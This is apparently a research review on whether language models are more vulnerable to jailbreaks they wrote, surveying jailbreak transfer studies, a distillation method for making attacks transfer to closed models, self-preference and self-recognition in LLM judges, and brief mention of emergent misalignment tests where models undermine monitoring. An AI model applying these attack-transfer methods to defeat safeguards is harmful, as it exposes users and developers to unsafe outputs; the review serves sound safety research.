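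Angell and colleagues applied a fixed set of 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Twenty open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families answered each input ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. An input's strength on a source model is the average of its ten scores on that model, and it succeeds on a target model if its highest score there reaches 0.5.

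The researchers then measured how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target had higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength predicts success no better than chance. This measure avoids one problem with transfer rates because it depends on which inputs work on the target, not directly on how many.

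No pair of very similar models had weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary, perhaps because some jailbreaks work on nearly any model. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, giving fifteen pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models and two are Qwen models, so the trend could partly reflect a difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. The main text shows these relations in scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficient.

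Such a correlation could also arise because similar models have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make three pairs of models from different families more alike by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

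Similarity increased most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen2.5-14B was trained to imitate Gemma 2 27B. The two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity.

Once the student had trained on the teacher's harmless answers, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold tested. Strings tuned using the student's gradients also worked better on the teacher. An attacker could therefore collect harmless answers from a closed model, train an open model on them, and use the open model to develop attacks that transfer better to the closed one.

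The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it has a possible flaw: distillation also changes which jailbreaks count as strong on the student. If the added refusals made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that still worked would be stronger overall and would do better on any target, as happened with the injections that succeeded against GPT-5. The main text reports the comparison only for transfer to the teacher. If transfer to an unrelated third model rose by less, that would show that similarity to the teacher mattered.

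The later conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks in which the model plays a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Xu, Hu and colleagues found something similar with different models. CipherChat, which uses ciphers, had the lowest transfer ratio of their thirteen methods, 0.14, while a method based on ordinary persuasion had 0.90. Attacks that language models write are mostly ordinary prose, so they should transfer better than tuned strings and be less specific to any one model.

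Transfer also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines nonsensical strings added to harmful requests and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer. One concerns how the model represents the request without the string. If strings from two source models are paired with different requests, one model's attacks may therefore seem to transfer better even if the strings are equally good.

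### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the model

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks in data space, which change the input that any model could read, from attacks in representation space, which change the numbers inside one particular model. In language models, representation-space attacks succeeded on the model they were built for and failed on others, even if shared representations help other attacks to transfer.

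The paper proves the distinction for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. As a toy example, suppose both networks take two numbers and output $3x_1+x_2$. Network A stores the inputs in the order $(x_1,x_2)$, while network B stores them as $(x_2,x_1)$ and adjusts its final step to match. Adding 1 to the input $x_1$ raises both outputs by 3. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises A's output by 3 but B's by only 1, because B's first stored number is $x_2$.

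Image attacks on models that handle both text and pictures are an intermediate case. According to a later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, image attacks behave much like representation-space attacks because each model converts images into its own internal format. Text, by contrast, reaches a model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Representation-space attacks can transfer between such models when their internal geometries are sufficiently aligned, so the degree of similarity between models matters here too.

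This is consistent with Angell and colleagues, whose measure compares which instructions lie close together in each network. A and B in the toy example would match perfectly on this measure, because swapping two numbers leaves all distances unchanged. A text attack should transfer between them, but an internal attack would transfer only if someone first translated it from one arrangement to the other.

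### Is an exact copy more than a very similar model?

A model that attacks itself with text works only through the text it reads and writes. If two models had different parameters but gave the same probabilities for every possible text, any jailbreak would succeed equally often on both, whichever of them wrote it. Shared parameters can therefore matter to a text attack only by making the attacking model and the target behave alike, which makes an exact copy the extreme case of a similar model.

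However, attack success may not rise evenly as similarity approaches that of an exact copy. Two models may respond alike to ordinary instructions but differ on the unusual inputs that attacks rely on, as the failures between the two Llama2 models suggest. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 between different models, and an exact copy has a similarity of 1, so we can't infer the success rate on a copy from their trend.

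Lightly retrained copies could fill the gap. Researchers could have one model write jailbreaks without feedback, then test them on an exact copy, several copies with increasing amounts of extra training, siblings and unrelated models. After adjusting for how easy each target is to jailbreak in general, they could see whether success on the exact copy fits the trend across the other models or exceeds it. They would need new replies from the exact copy, because the similarity study measures strength and success from the same ten replies, which would make any model appear to predict itself almost perfectly.

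One well-known effect requires more than close similarity between models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers acquired the trait, though the numbers never referred to owls. This generally worked only if both models had started from the same parameters or closely matching ones. The mathematical reason is that when two models share a starting point, a small training step that brings one model's outputs closer to the other's also tends to move its parameters toward the other's.

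Subliminal learning happens through training. A jailbreak or prompt injection doesn't change the target's parameters, and showing a model the same number sequences in its prompt did not pass on the trait. Subliminal learning is therefore no reason to expect a model to be vulnerable to its own attacks. It could matter if a developer trained the target on text from the attacking model, but then the training would have changed the target before the attack began.

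## Do language models prefer their own text?

Most research on how a model responds to its own text comes from outside the study of attacks. Developers use language models as judges to compare chatbots' answers, rank models on leaderboards and supply the preferences used to train new models. A judge may therefore have to score its own answers. If it favours them, the results are skewed, and the same tendency might make a model more vulnerable to attacks it wrote.

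### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, models A and B both summarise a news article. A then compares the two unlabelled summaries and picks the one it rates higher. The researcher repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because many models favour a text because of its position. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Researchers either average the two results or count only the choices that stay the same in both orders.

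If a model picks its own summary 80% of the time, it may be biased or it may write better summaries. To tell which, researchers measure quality independently, using human ratings, tasks with a known right answer, or a majority vote of "gold judges", which are models unrelated to the ones under test. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced the use of gold judges for open-ended tasks.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes and defined the bias as

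$$P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own})-P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{people prefer other}).$$

An unbiased judge scores zero because it agrees with people equally often in both situations, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4's verdict matched theirs in 1,852 (94.5%). They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4's verdict matched in 118 (42.5%). The bias is 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Most of the others were close to zero, and three were negative.

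The formula controls for quality only as well as the votes measure it. Suppose a model's answers are better in 90 of 100 pairs and voters get one pair in ten wrong. Voters will then prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, but the model's own answer is better in nine of those. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in only half of the 18 pairs, and the formula would give that judge a bias of about 0.49. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so voter error could account for much of its bias score.

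### Two studies from 2024

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then paired each model's summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers, and asked the model which summary in each pair was better and, separately, which one it had written.

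GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. They also recognised their own summaries more often than chance, with GPT-4 the most accurate at 73.5%. But these averages include comparisons with human summaries, which were the easiest to tell apart from a model's own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

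The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it, even when the test articles came from the other collection. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summary lengths, followed the same linear trend.

This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes self-preference. The training rewarded a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the preference test used the same kind of pair, so the tendency to choose its own summary may have carried over from the training to the test.

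Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries. They argued that quality could not explain the preference, because for any two models, the shares of comparisons in which each favoured its own summary added up to more than 1. If both models judged by the same standard, they would favour the same summary in each comparison, and the shares would add up to exactly 1. This works like the double difference for attacks, in which the general strengths of the models that write the attacks cancel. However, the sum also exceeds 1 if the two models judge by different standards and each writes to its own.

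*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger panel of ten models, including GPT-4, three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models. Each model wrote questions meant to reveal which model had answered them, for example by asking for an invented being with three unusual powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

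No model consistently picked its own answers. Weaker models tended to pick the answers of stronger ones, while stronger models tended to pick their own, and the order roughly matched public rankings of ability. When accuracy on a particular question was high, the answers often had a telltale preamble or unusual formatting. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

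Davidson and colleagues therefore found no general self-recognition, and their preference test suggests that the models' judgements of quality outweighed any preference for their own text. But they did not rule out self-preference. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. These shares add up to about 118%, so this pair shows the same kind of surplus over 100% as the news summaries, though it is only one of 45 pairs.

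The studies' designs help explain their different conclusions. Two summaries of the same article have similar content, so small differences in style can decide which one a model chooses, whereas open-ended answers from ten models vary widely in quality. Panickssery and colleagues also measured the probabilities behind each choice, which can show slight preferences. Davidson and colleagues used only the choices, and they left out human text, the alternative that models had found easiest to recognise.

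### Is the model's own text simply better?

Strong models write good answers, so a strong model that judges fairly will often choose its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, who found that on tasks with a known right answer, most of the self-preference of strong judges was warranted because their answers were correct.

The suspicious cases are those in which a judge prefers its own answer although it is the worse one. But a model that could not solve a problem may also struggle to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model:

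$$\Delta=P(\text{picks own inferior answer})-P(\text{picks another model's inferior answer}).$$

In both cases the alternative is the same better answer. If the judge is merely confused by the problem, the two probabilities should match. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The third column is the difference in percentage points, calculated from the two columns that the paper reports. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and AlpacaEval is a collection of everyday requests.

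| Judge and task | Picks own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM summaries | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |

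The first two rows come from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, in which the apparent self-preference reversed. GPT-5 alone decided which summaries were inferior, and the substitutes may have been less bad than the judge's own. The negative figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries, but they undermine the claim that it favoured them.

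Roytburg and colleagues report that only 10.4% of the bias measured across 37,448 comparisons exceeded the control. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant once the control was taken into account. The average reduction can hide bias that remains in some models, because a judge whose bias becomes negative counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On a set of mathematics problems, the average reduction was nearly 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B's bias fell only from 54 points to 20, a result based on just 20 problems. Larger models were more likely to retain some bias.

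### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour familiar text, and that a model's own text is usually the most familiar to it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For each pair of chatbot answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity and recorded which answer the judge chose. They used human votes on the same pairs as a baseline, since people may also prefer fluent, predictable answers.

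Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, the effect was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. On this account, self-preference is a by-product of favouring familiar text, and a judge would favour equally familiar text from another model just as much.

The main gap is that the researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the model with by far the largest bias. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured familiar text more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on these models' own answers, so this test couldn't show whether the models treat their own text differently from other familiar text.

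Models respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy was lower after a model's own text than after other models' text, even when all the models wrote and read in the same persona, such as a pirate. When a model read its own text, entropy was slightly higher if it had both written and read in a persona other than its usual assistant one, and higher still if the writing and reading personas differed. Lower entropy does not necessarily mean that a model would rate the text higher.

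Familiarity might also explain a preference that models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* examined matrices of writer and judge models, in which the judges chose between model-written and human-written texts. The models preferred model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own. That fits the news summaries, where self-preference was strongest against human writers. If language models find one another's prose familiar, a model that prefers its own summary to a journalist's might prefer a competitor's summary to the journalist's just as much.

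### Can models recognise what they wrote?

Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. If recognition were the main cause of this preference, models that can't recognise their own text should show little of it.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which of the ten had written each of a set of short essays, stories and explanations. The models were right 10–11% of the time, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For texts of about 500 words, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, although those models had written 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models were right 72% of the time on average, but always answering no would have been right 90% of the time.

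This test can miss recognition, as GPT-5's written reasoning shows. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it took GPT-5 to be an unreleased model. A model learns about other models from its training data, which may contain nothing about the model itself. It could therefore respond consistently to its own style but have no reason to connect that style with its own name.

Differences in quality also make self-recognition hard to measure. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models often claim to have written text that they rate highly. They recognized their own text almost perfectly when the other author was weaker, but did worse than chance when it was stronger. In paired comparisons, preference statistically accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition. The correlation that Panickssery and colleagues saw before training could therefore mean that models claim a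 summary because they prefer it, rather than the reverse. When the researchers compared only authors of similar ability, some models still did better than chance on some tests, but few samples remained.

Newer models may be better at recognizing who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can identify a human or AI author from a single text, and that they are more accurate with authors they rate as familiar. The failures found in 2025 may therefore not apply to the newest models. But better recognition would not by itself show that recognizing an author makes a judge biased.

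### A model's own name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether models favour their own names. In most of its 72 experiments, a model had to pair each word in a list with one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini". Half the words were strongly positive, like "love", and half were strongly negative, like "war".

On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o answered 98% of the items in GPT's favour when the other name was Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which gives the model no information about its identity, the share fell to 53%, indistinguishable from chance. The researchers could therefore assign the model an identity, and the share rose to 94% when they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

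Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that it showed no significant preference between the two names when told it was ChatGPT. In models from four other families, preferences also followed the assigned identity, at least in part. The preference extended to an invented model called Kingo and to the company that supposedly made it.

The effect also appeared in practical judgements, though it was small on the scale used. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12 respectively.

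Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a part, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. But that instruction left the assigned identity in place, so the result doesn't rule out role-play. They also found that models given no identity still pair words such as "me" with positive words, but a model could have learned that from the way people write about themselves.

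None of these tests had a model judge text it had written. Panickssery and colleagues did this with news summaries, which they labelled with the wrong authors. On one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own. On the other, the labels had no clear effect. They had no clear effect on Llama 2 in either collection.

Real model names also have reputations, which can affect scores. Saraf and colleagues, for example, found that the label "Claude" raised scores from judges made by different developers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". They asked ten models to each choose 20 plot elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate the selections on a seven-point scale.

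All ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored selections higher with the label "your own selection" than with the other label, by about 0.4 points on average. Whether the label was true made almost no difference.

Revealing authorship doesn't always have this effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the models' identities to judges of medical answers reduced self-preference by about 8%. Telling a model that it is dealing with itself doesn't always make it more generous, either. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing a money-sharing game against themselves, and the models contributed more under some instructions and less under others.

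Most self-preference experiments hide who wrote each text, so a model's bias toward its own name can't explain their results unless the model recognises its own writing. That bias matters more when a judge knows which answer is its own, as when a model reviews its earlier work in the same conversation.

### Separating justified from unjustified preference

If self-preference were a distinct process inside a model, researchers might be able to switch it off without harming the model's judgement. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. When Llama chose its own summary, they counted the self-preference as justified if three judge models from other families agreed with the choice, and as unjustified if the judges preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

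The researchers used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal representations while it runs. They built some vectors from the average difference between the representations behind unbiased and biased choices, and found others by adjusting the numbers until the model made the desired choices. They compared both kinds with a form of training on preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the percentage of Llama's original choices that each method reversed. An ideal method would score 100 in the first column of figures and 0 in the other two.

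| Method | Unjustified choice of own text | Justified choice of own text | Correct choice of other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Average difference, authors shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Search, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Search, authors shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Preference training | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The first two vectors reversed nearly all unjustified choices, but also most of the justified ones. They seem to have pushed Llama towards the other model's summary regardless of quality. The search vector with hidden authors reversed about half of all correct choices, as tossing a coin would. Preference training removed less of the bias but did far less damage.

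Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that self-preference has, at least in part, a simple internal representation. But their results fit equally well with a vector that just represents choosing the other text. The experiment used only one small judge, one rival and one kind of task, so it does not show that unjustified self-preference is a separate process.

### How large is the bias in recent models?

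Measurements from 2026 give no single figure. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were at most a quarter of a point apart on a ten-point scale. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The bias is

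$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}},$$

where $\rho$ is how often the judge firmly chose its own answer. The baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it firmly chose a given answer when both came from other models. The table shows five of the 20 judges, with rates in per cent and the bias in percentage points.

| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
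| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6 | 38.8 | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of others. The average over all 20 is less than +2 points, so these models show no general self-preference, although some individual judges are strongly biased. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer when the order was reversed, so a score near zero isn't always a sign of fairness.

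The baseline used by Yang and colleagues can't fully remove a judge's preference for a particular style, although they say it does. It counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so a preference for long answers, for example, raises the baseline for one answer in the pair and lowers it for the other. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will therefore still seem to favour itself.

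Chae and colleagues tested newer models and found a similar average. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 points for Claude Opus 4.7, while Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower. Most judges also rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly, which suggests that the selections were good.

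To control for this, the researchers fitted an additive model much like the one for attacks, with terms for each judge's severity, the quality of each model's selections and whether a model was judging its own selections. The last term was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This estimate excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. With them included, the estimate was 0.18, but there was no significant bias in a version of the additive model that let the effect differ between judges.

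The experiment used a fixed list of plot elements so that wording could not affect the results. It is therefore good evidence that models don't favour their own choices of content when authorship is hidden. But if self-preference comes from familiar wording, the experiment could not have detected it.

Two other studies found self-preference in every judge they tested. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, each medical judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reported a positive self-preference score for every judge. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Qwen models also favoured text from other Qwen models in nine of the twelve pairings.

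Comparing a judge with outside judges on the same answer keeps differences between answers from distorting the result, but it assumes that the outside judges apply the right standard. A model that gives more weight to caution in medical answers than the outside judges do will write cautious answers and rank them higher than those judges do. The comparison would count this as a preference for its own text, even if the model would rank an equally cautious answer by another model just as high.

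## Could a preference for own text explain successful self-attacks?

In self-preference experiments, a model ranks or scores texts. An attack succeeds only if it gets the model to do something, such as answer a forbidden question, follow a planted instruction or mislabel a film review. A model could rate its own prose highly and still refuse every harmful request written in it. Self-preference can therefore explain successful self-attacks only if preferring a text also makes the model more likely to do what the attacker wants.

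### From familiarity to compliance

A preference for own text could help self-attacks if a model's own text is more familiar to it, familiar text makes it less suspicious, and a less suspicious model is more likely to comply. Even if every link holds, the combined effect could be very small. Suppose that a model's own attacks have a log-perplexity 0.2 lower for it than other models' attacks, that each one-unit drop makes the target 10 percentage points less likely to become suspicious, and that suspicion stops four in five attacks that would otherwise succeed. The self-attack advantage is then 0.2 × 10 × 0.8, or 1.6 points. Two such models would have a double difference of 3.2 points, which is too small to detect even with 1,500 test cases per cell.

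A model's own attacks are plausibly familiar to it, but they may not be much more familiar than attacks written by other models. The gap would be narrower because the target isn't given the instructions used to write the attacks, and because language models seem to favor one another's text.

The link between familiarity and suspicion is weaker. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour low-perplexity answers, but those judges were rating quality, not danger. A survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), connects low perplexity with successful attacks for a different reason. Many defences use a filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts, so fluent attacks are more likely to reach the target. This helps any fluent author, and would favour self-attacks only if the filter used the target model to calculate perplexity.

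Attacks can also succeed with unfamiliar text. The nonsensical strings that Zou and colleagues tuned worked on several chatbots, although no model would be likely to write them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found something similar when one model tried to persuade another to change its answer to a question. The target adopted the suggested answer in 46.3% of cases when it saw only the persuader's message, and in 65.8% when it also saw the reasoning behind the message. The rate was still 61.6% when the researchers replaced that reasoning with random tokens of the same length, and it rose to 70.9% when they replaced it with repetitions of the conclusion.

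Random tokens are about as unfamiliar as text can be, so their unfamiliarity did not make the target more resistant. But the message itself was still ordinary prose, and the experiment did not vary its familiarity. In another condition, the researchers substituted a different model's reasoning about the same question, and the rate fell to 32.4%. Authorship may explain that drop, but so might any contradictions between the substituted reasoning and the message it accompanied.

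Refusal training mostly teaches a model to respond to what a request is for, but the last link depends on the target refusing a text because it seems strange. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, removed the words of a harmful request one at a time and recorded how much each removal changed Llama 2's reading of its intent. In their worked example, the two most revealing words accounted for 41% of the total effect before safety training and 58% afterwards. Plain harmful questions are familiar English, yet GPT-3.5 usually refused them in Kim and colleagues' experiment unless the wording hid the purpose. Familiar wording could help to hide a purpose, but it doesn't do so by itself.

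### Could a model recognise its own tricks?

The opposing argument is that a model should be good at spotting its own attacks. If it tends to write attacks with the same few cover stories, it has learned those patterns and might recognize them when it reads them. This would be more likely if its developer had included attacks by earlier versions of the model in its safety training. On this view, self-attacks should succeed less often than we would expect from the model's strength as an attacker and its weakness as a target.

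The target would have to recognise the pattern in a single text, without being asked to look for it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found that models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one. Still, when a single text arrived in a user's message, as most attacks do, 19 of 23 model configurations did significantly better than chance. This estimate is for authors as capable as the model itself, so it accounts for models' tendency to claim good writing as their own. But the researchers told each model that it had written half the texts and asked it to decide whether each one was its own, which an attacker would not do.

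Recognising its own text could also make a model more trusting instead of more cautious. When the same researchers trained three models to recognise text they had *themselves* generated, the models became more likely to prefer it. The median increase was 25 percentage points when the models compared two texts and 7 points when they judged one. The tests measured opinions of quality, so they don't show whether the models would also have obeyed their own text more readily.

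Self-recognition could also matter for jailbreaks that insert invented replies into the conversation, as though the target had already complied. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* mentions, but does not test, the idea that recognising its own text may help a model resist such attacks, because it could detect that the replies were not its own. If so, replies written by a copy of the target would be the hardest to detect, and self-recognition would not protect the model against them.

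The closest test of whether training a model to recognise its own text affects its robustness involves harmful training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that develop broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and two open models on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, rewarding each model for picking the summary it had written.

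When GPT-4.1 received this recognition training after the bad examples, its average misalignment score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Training on correct advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so the improvement was not specific to recognition. When the training came before the bad examples, recognition training was the only one of four kinds that reduced all four measures of misalignment on GPT-4.1. It was also the most consistent across the three models, though not always the most effective.

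The four measures covered truthfulness, eight open-ended questions, and two scenarios in which a model could undermine its monitoring or frame a colleague. None used jailbreaks or prompt injections. The result suggests that self-recognition training can make a model's behaviour more stable under later training, but resisting an attack in a prompt is a different task. Researchers could run an attack matrix before and after recognition training to test whether self-attacks become less successful relative to attacks by other authors.

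### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an attack matrix showed an apparent self-attack advantage. The table shows what would happen to that advantage under each explanation if researchers changed one feature of the experiment.

| Explanation | A third model paraphrases the attacks | Attacks matched for perplexity | Authorship labelled truly or falsely | Sibling replaces the target | Another judge scores the replies | Harmless instructions or arguments replace the attacks |
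|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Shrinks | Disappears | No change | Mostly remains | No change | Remains |
| Self-recognition | Shrinks | Remains | Follows the label | Shrinks | No change | Remains |
| Shared weaknesses specific to attacks | Remains if ideas matter more than wording | Remains | No change | Shrinks if the sibling has different weaknesses | No change | Disappears |
| Tuning on the target | Shrinks | Mostly remains | No change | Shrinks | No change | Disappears unless the harmless text is also tuned |
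| Biased judge | No change if the judge sees only replies | No change if the judge sees only replies | No change if the judge sees no labels | Remains if the judge favours the whole family | Disappears | Disappears if a fixed rule does the scoring |

A target that recognizes an attack as its own writing could become more trusting, which would help the attack, or more cautious, which would hurt it. Either way, falsely labeling another text as the target's own should move the effect to that text. The label itself may also affect the target, which could treat a claim of authorship as an attempt at manipulation. Researchers would therefore need to put the same labels on other models' attacks.

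Paraphrasing will probably weaken every author's attacks, so a fall in the self-attack rate means little by itself. Comparing the double differences before and after paraphrasing is more informative. The third model should be unrelated to the models in the matrix, because it adds its own wording when it paraphrases.

No study found so far measures self-preference and attack success on the same models and texts. None tests whether an attack works better when its perplexity for the target is lower, or whether self-recognition training changes a model's resistance to its own attacks. The evidence for most cells of the table is therefore indirect. Such experiments may exist, because the search consisted of six arXiv queries, three of them limited to work from 2025 onwards, and did not cover the wider web, forums or news.

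### Near-identical models with different weaknesses

The clearest evidence on siblings comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small models trained on 25 mixtures of data, with three training runs per mixture. The runs for each mixture differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and other chance features of its training. They then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, which produced 150 models. For each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks, they collected 20 replies from every model.

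Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs when the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed. These figures may exaggerate the differences between models, because the best template can easily change when several are almost equally good. Another result doesn't depend on which template is best. The researchers could always tell which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from by how often it did not refuse each of 3,211 prompts. A random selection of 50 prompts was enough 98% of the time.

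Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds presumably write in much the same way, so each one's text should be almost as familiar to the other as its own. If familiarity explained a self-attack advantage, most of that advantage should remain when one model attacks the other, whereas an advantage based on weaknesses specific to one model should shrink. Chang and colleagues show that such weaknesses exist, at least in models with up to a billion parameters. But they tested the same jailbreaks on all the models, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model can write attacks that fit its own weaknesses without first trying them out.

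Lin and colleagues studied attacks tuned on Llama2-7B and measured how much the added text affected the model's reading of the request. One attack, a string of tokens, accounted for 63% of the total effect on Llama2-7B and 35% on the larger Llama2-13B. For another, written in ordinary prose by a language model, the share fell from 67% to 43%. Changing the order of the added passages reduced the prose attack's share on Llama2-7B to 49%, which suggests that its effect depended on the exact arrangement and that a paraphrase would weaken it.

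These figures come from one worked example and measure influence on the model's reading, not the success rate over many requests. Still, they fit the explanation based on tuning, which also covers the 36-point double difference for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Could the judge create the advantage?

The choice of judge can change measured success rates by far more than any plausible self-attack advantage. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three open models. On average, 96.0% of attacks written in languages with little training data were judged successful when the judge looked for refusal phrases, compared with 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the same attacks using detailed instructions.

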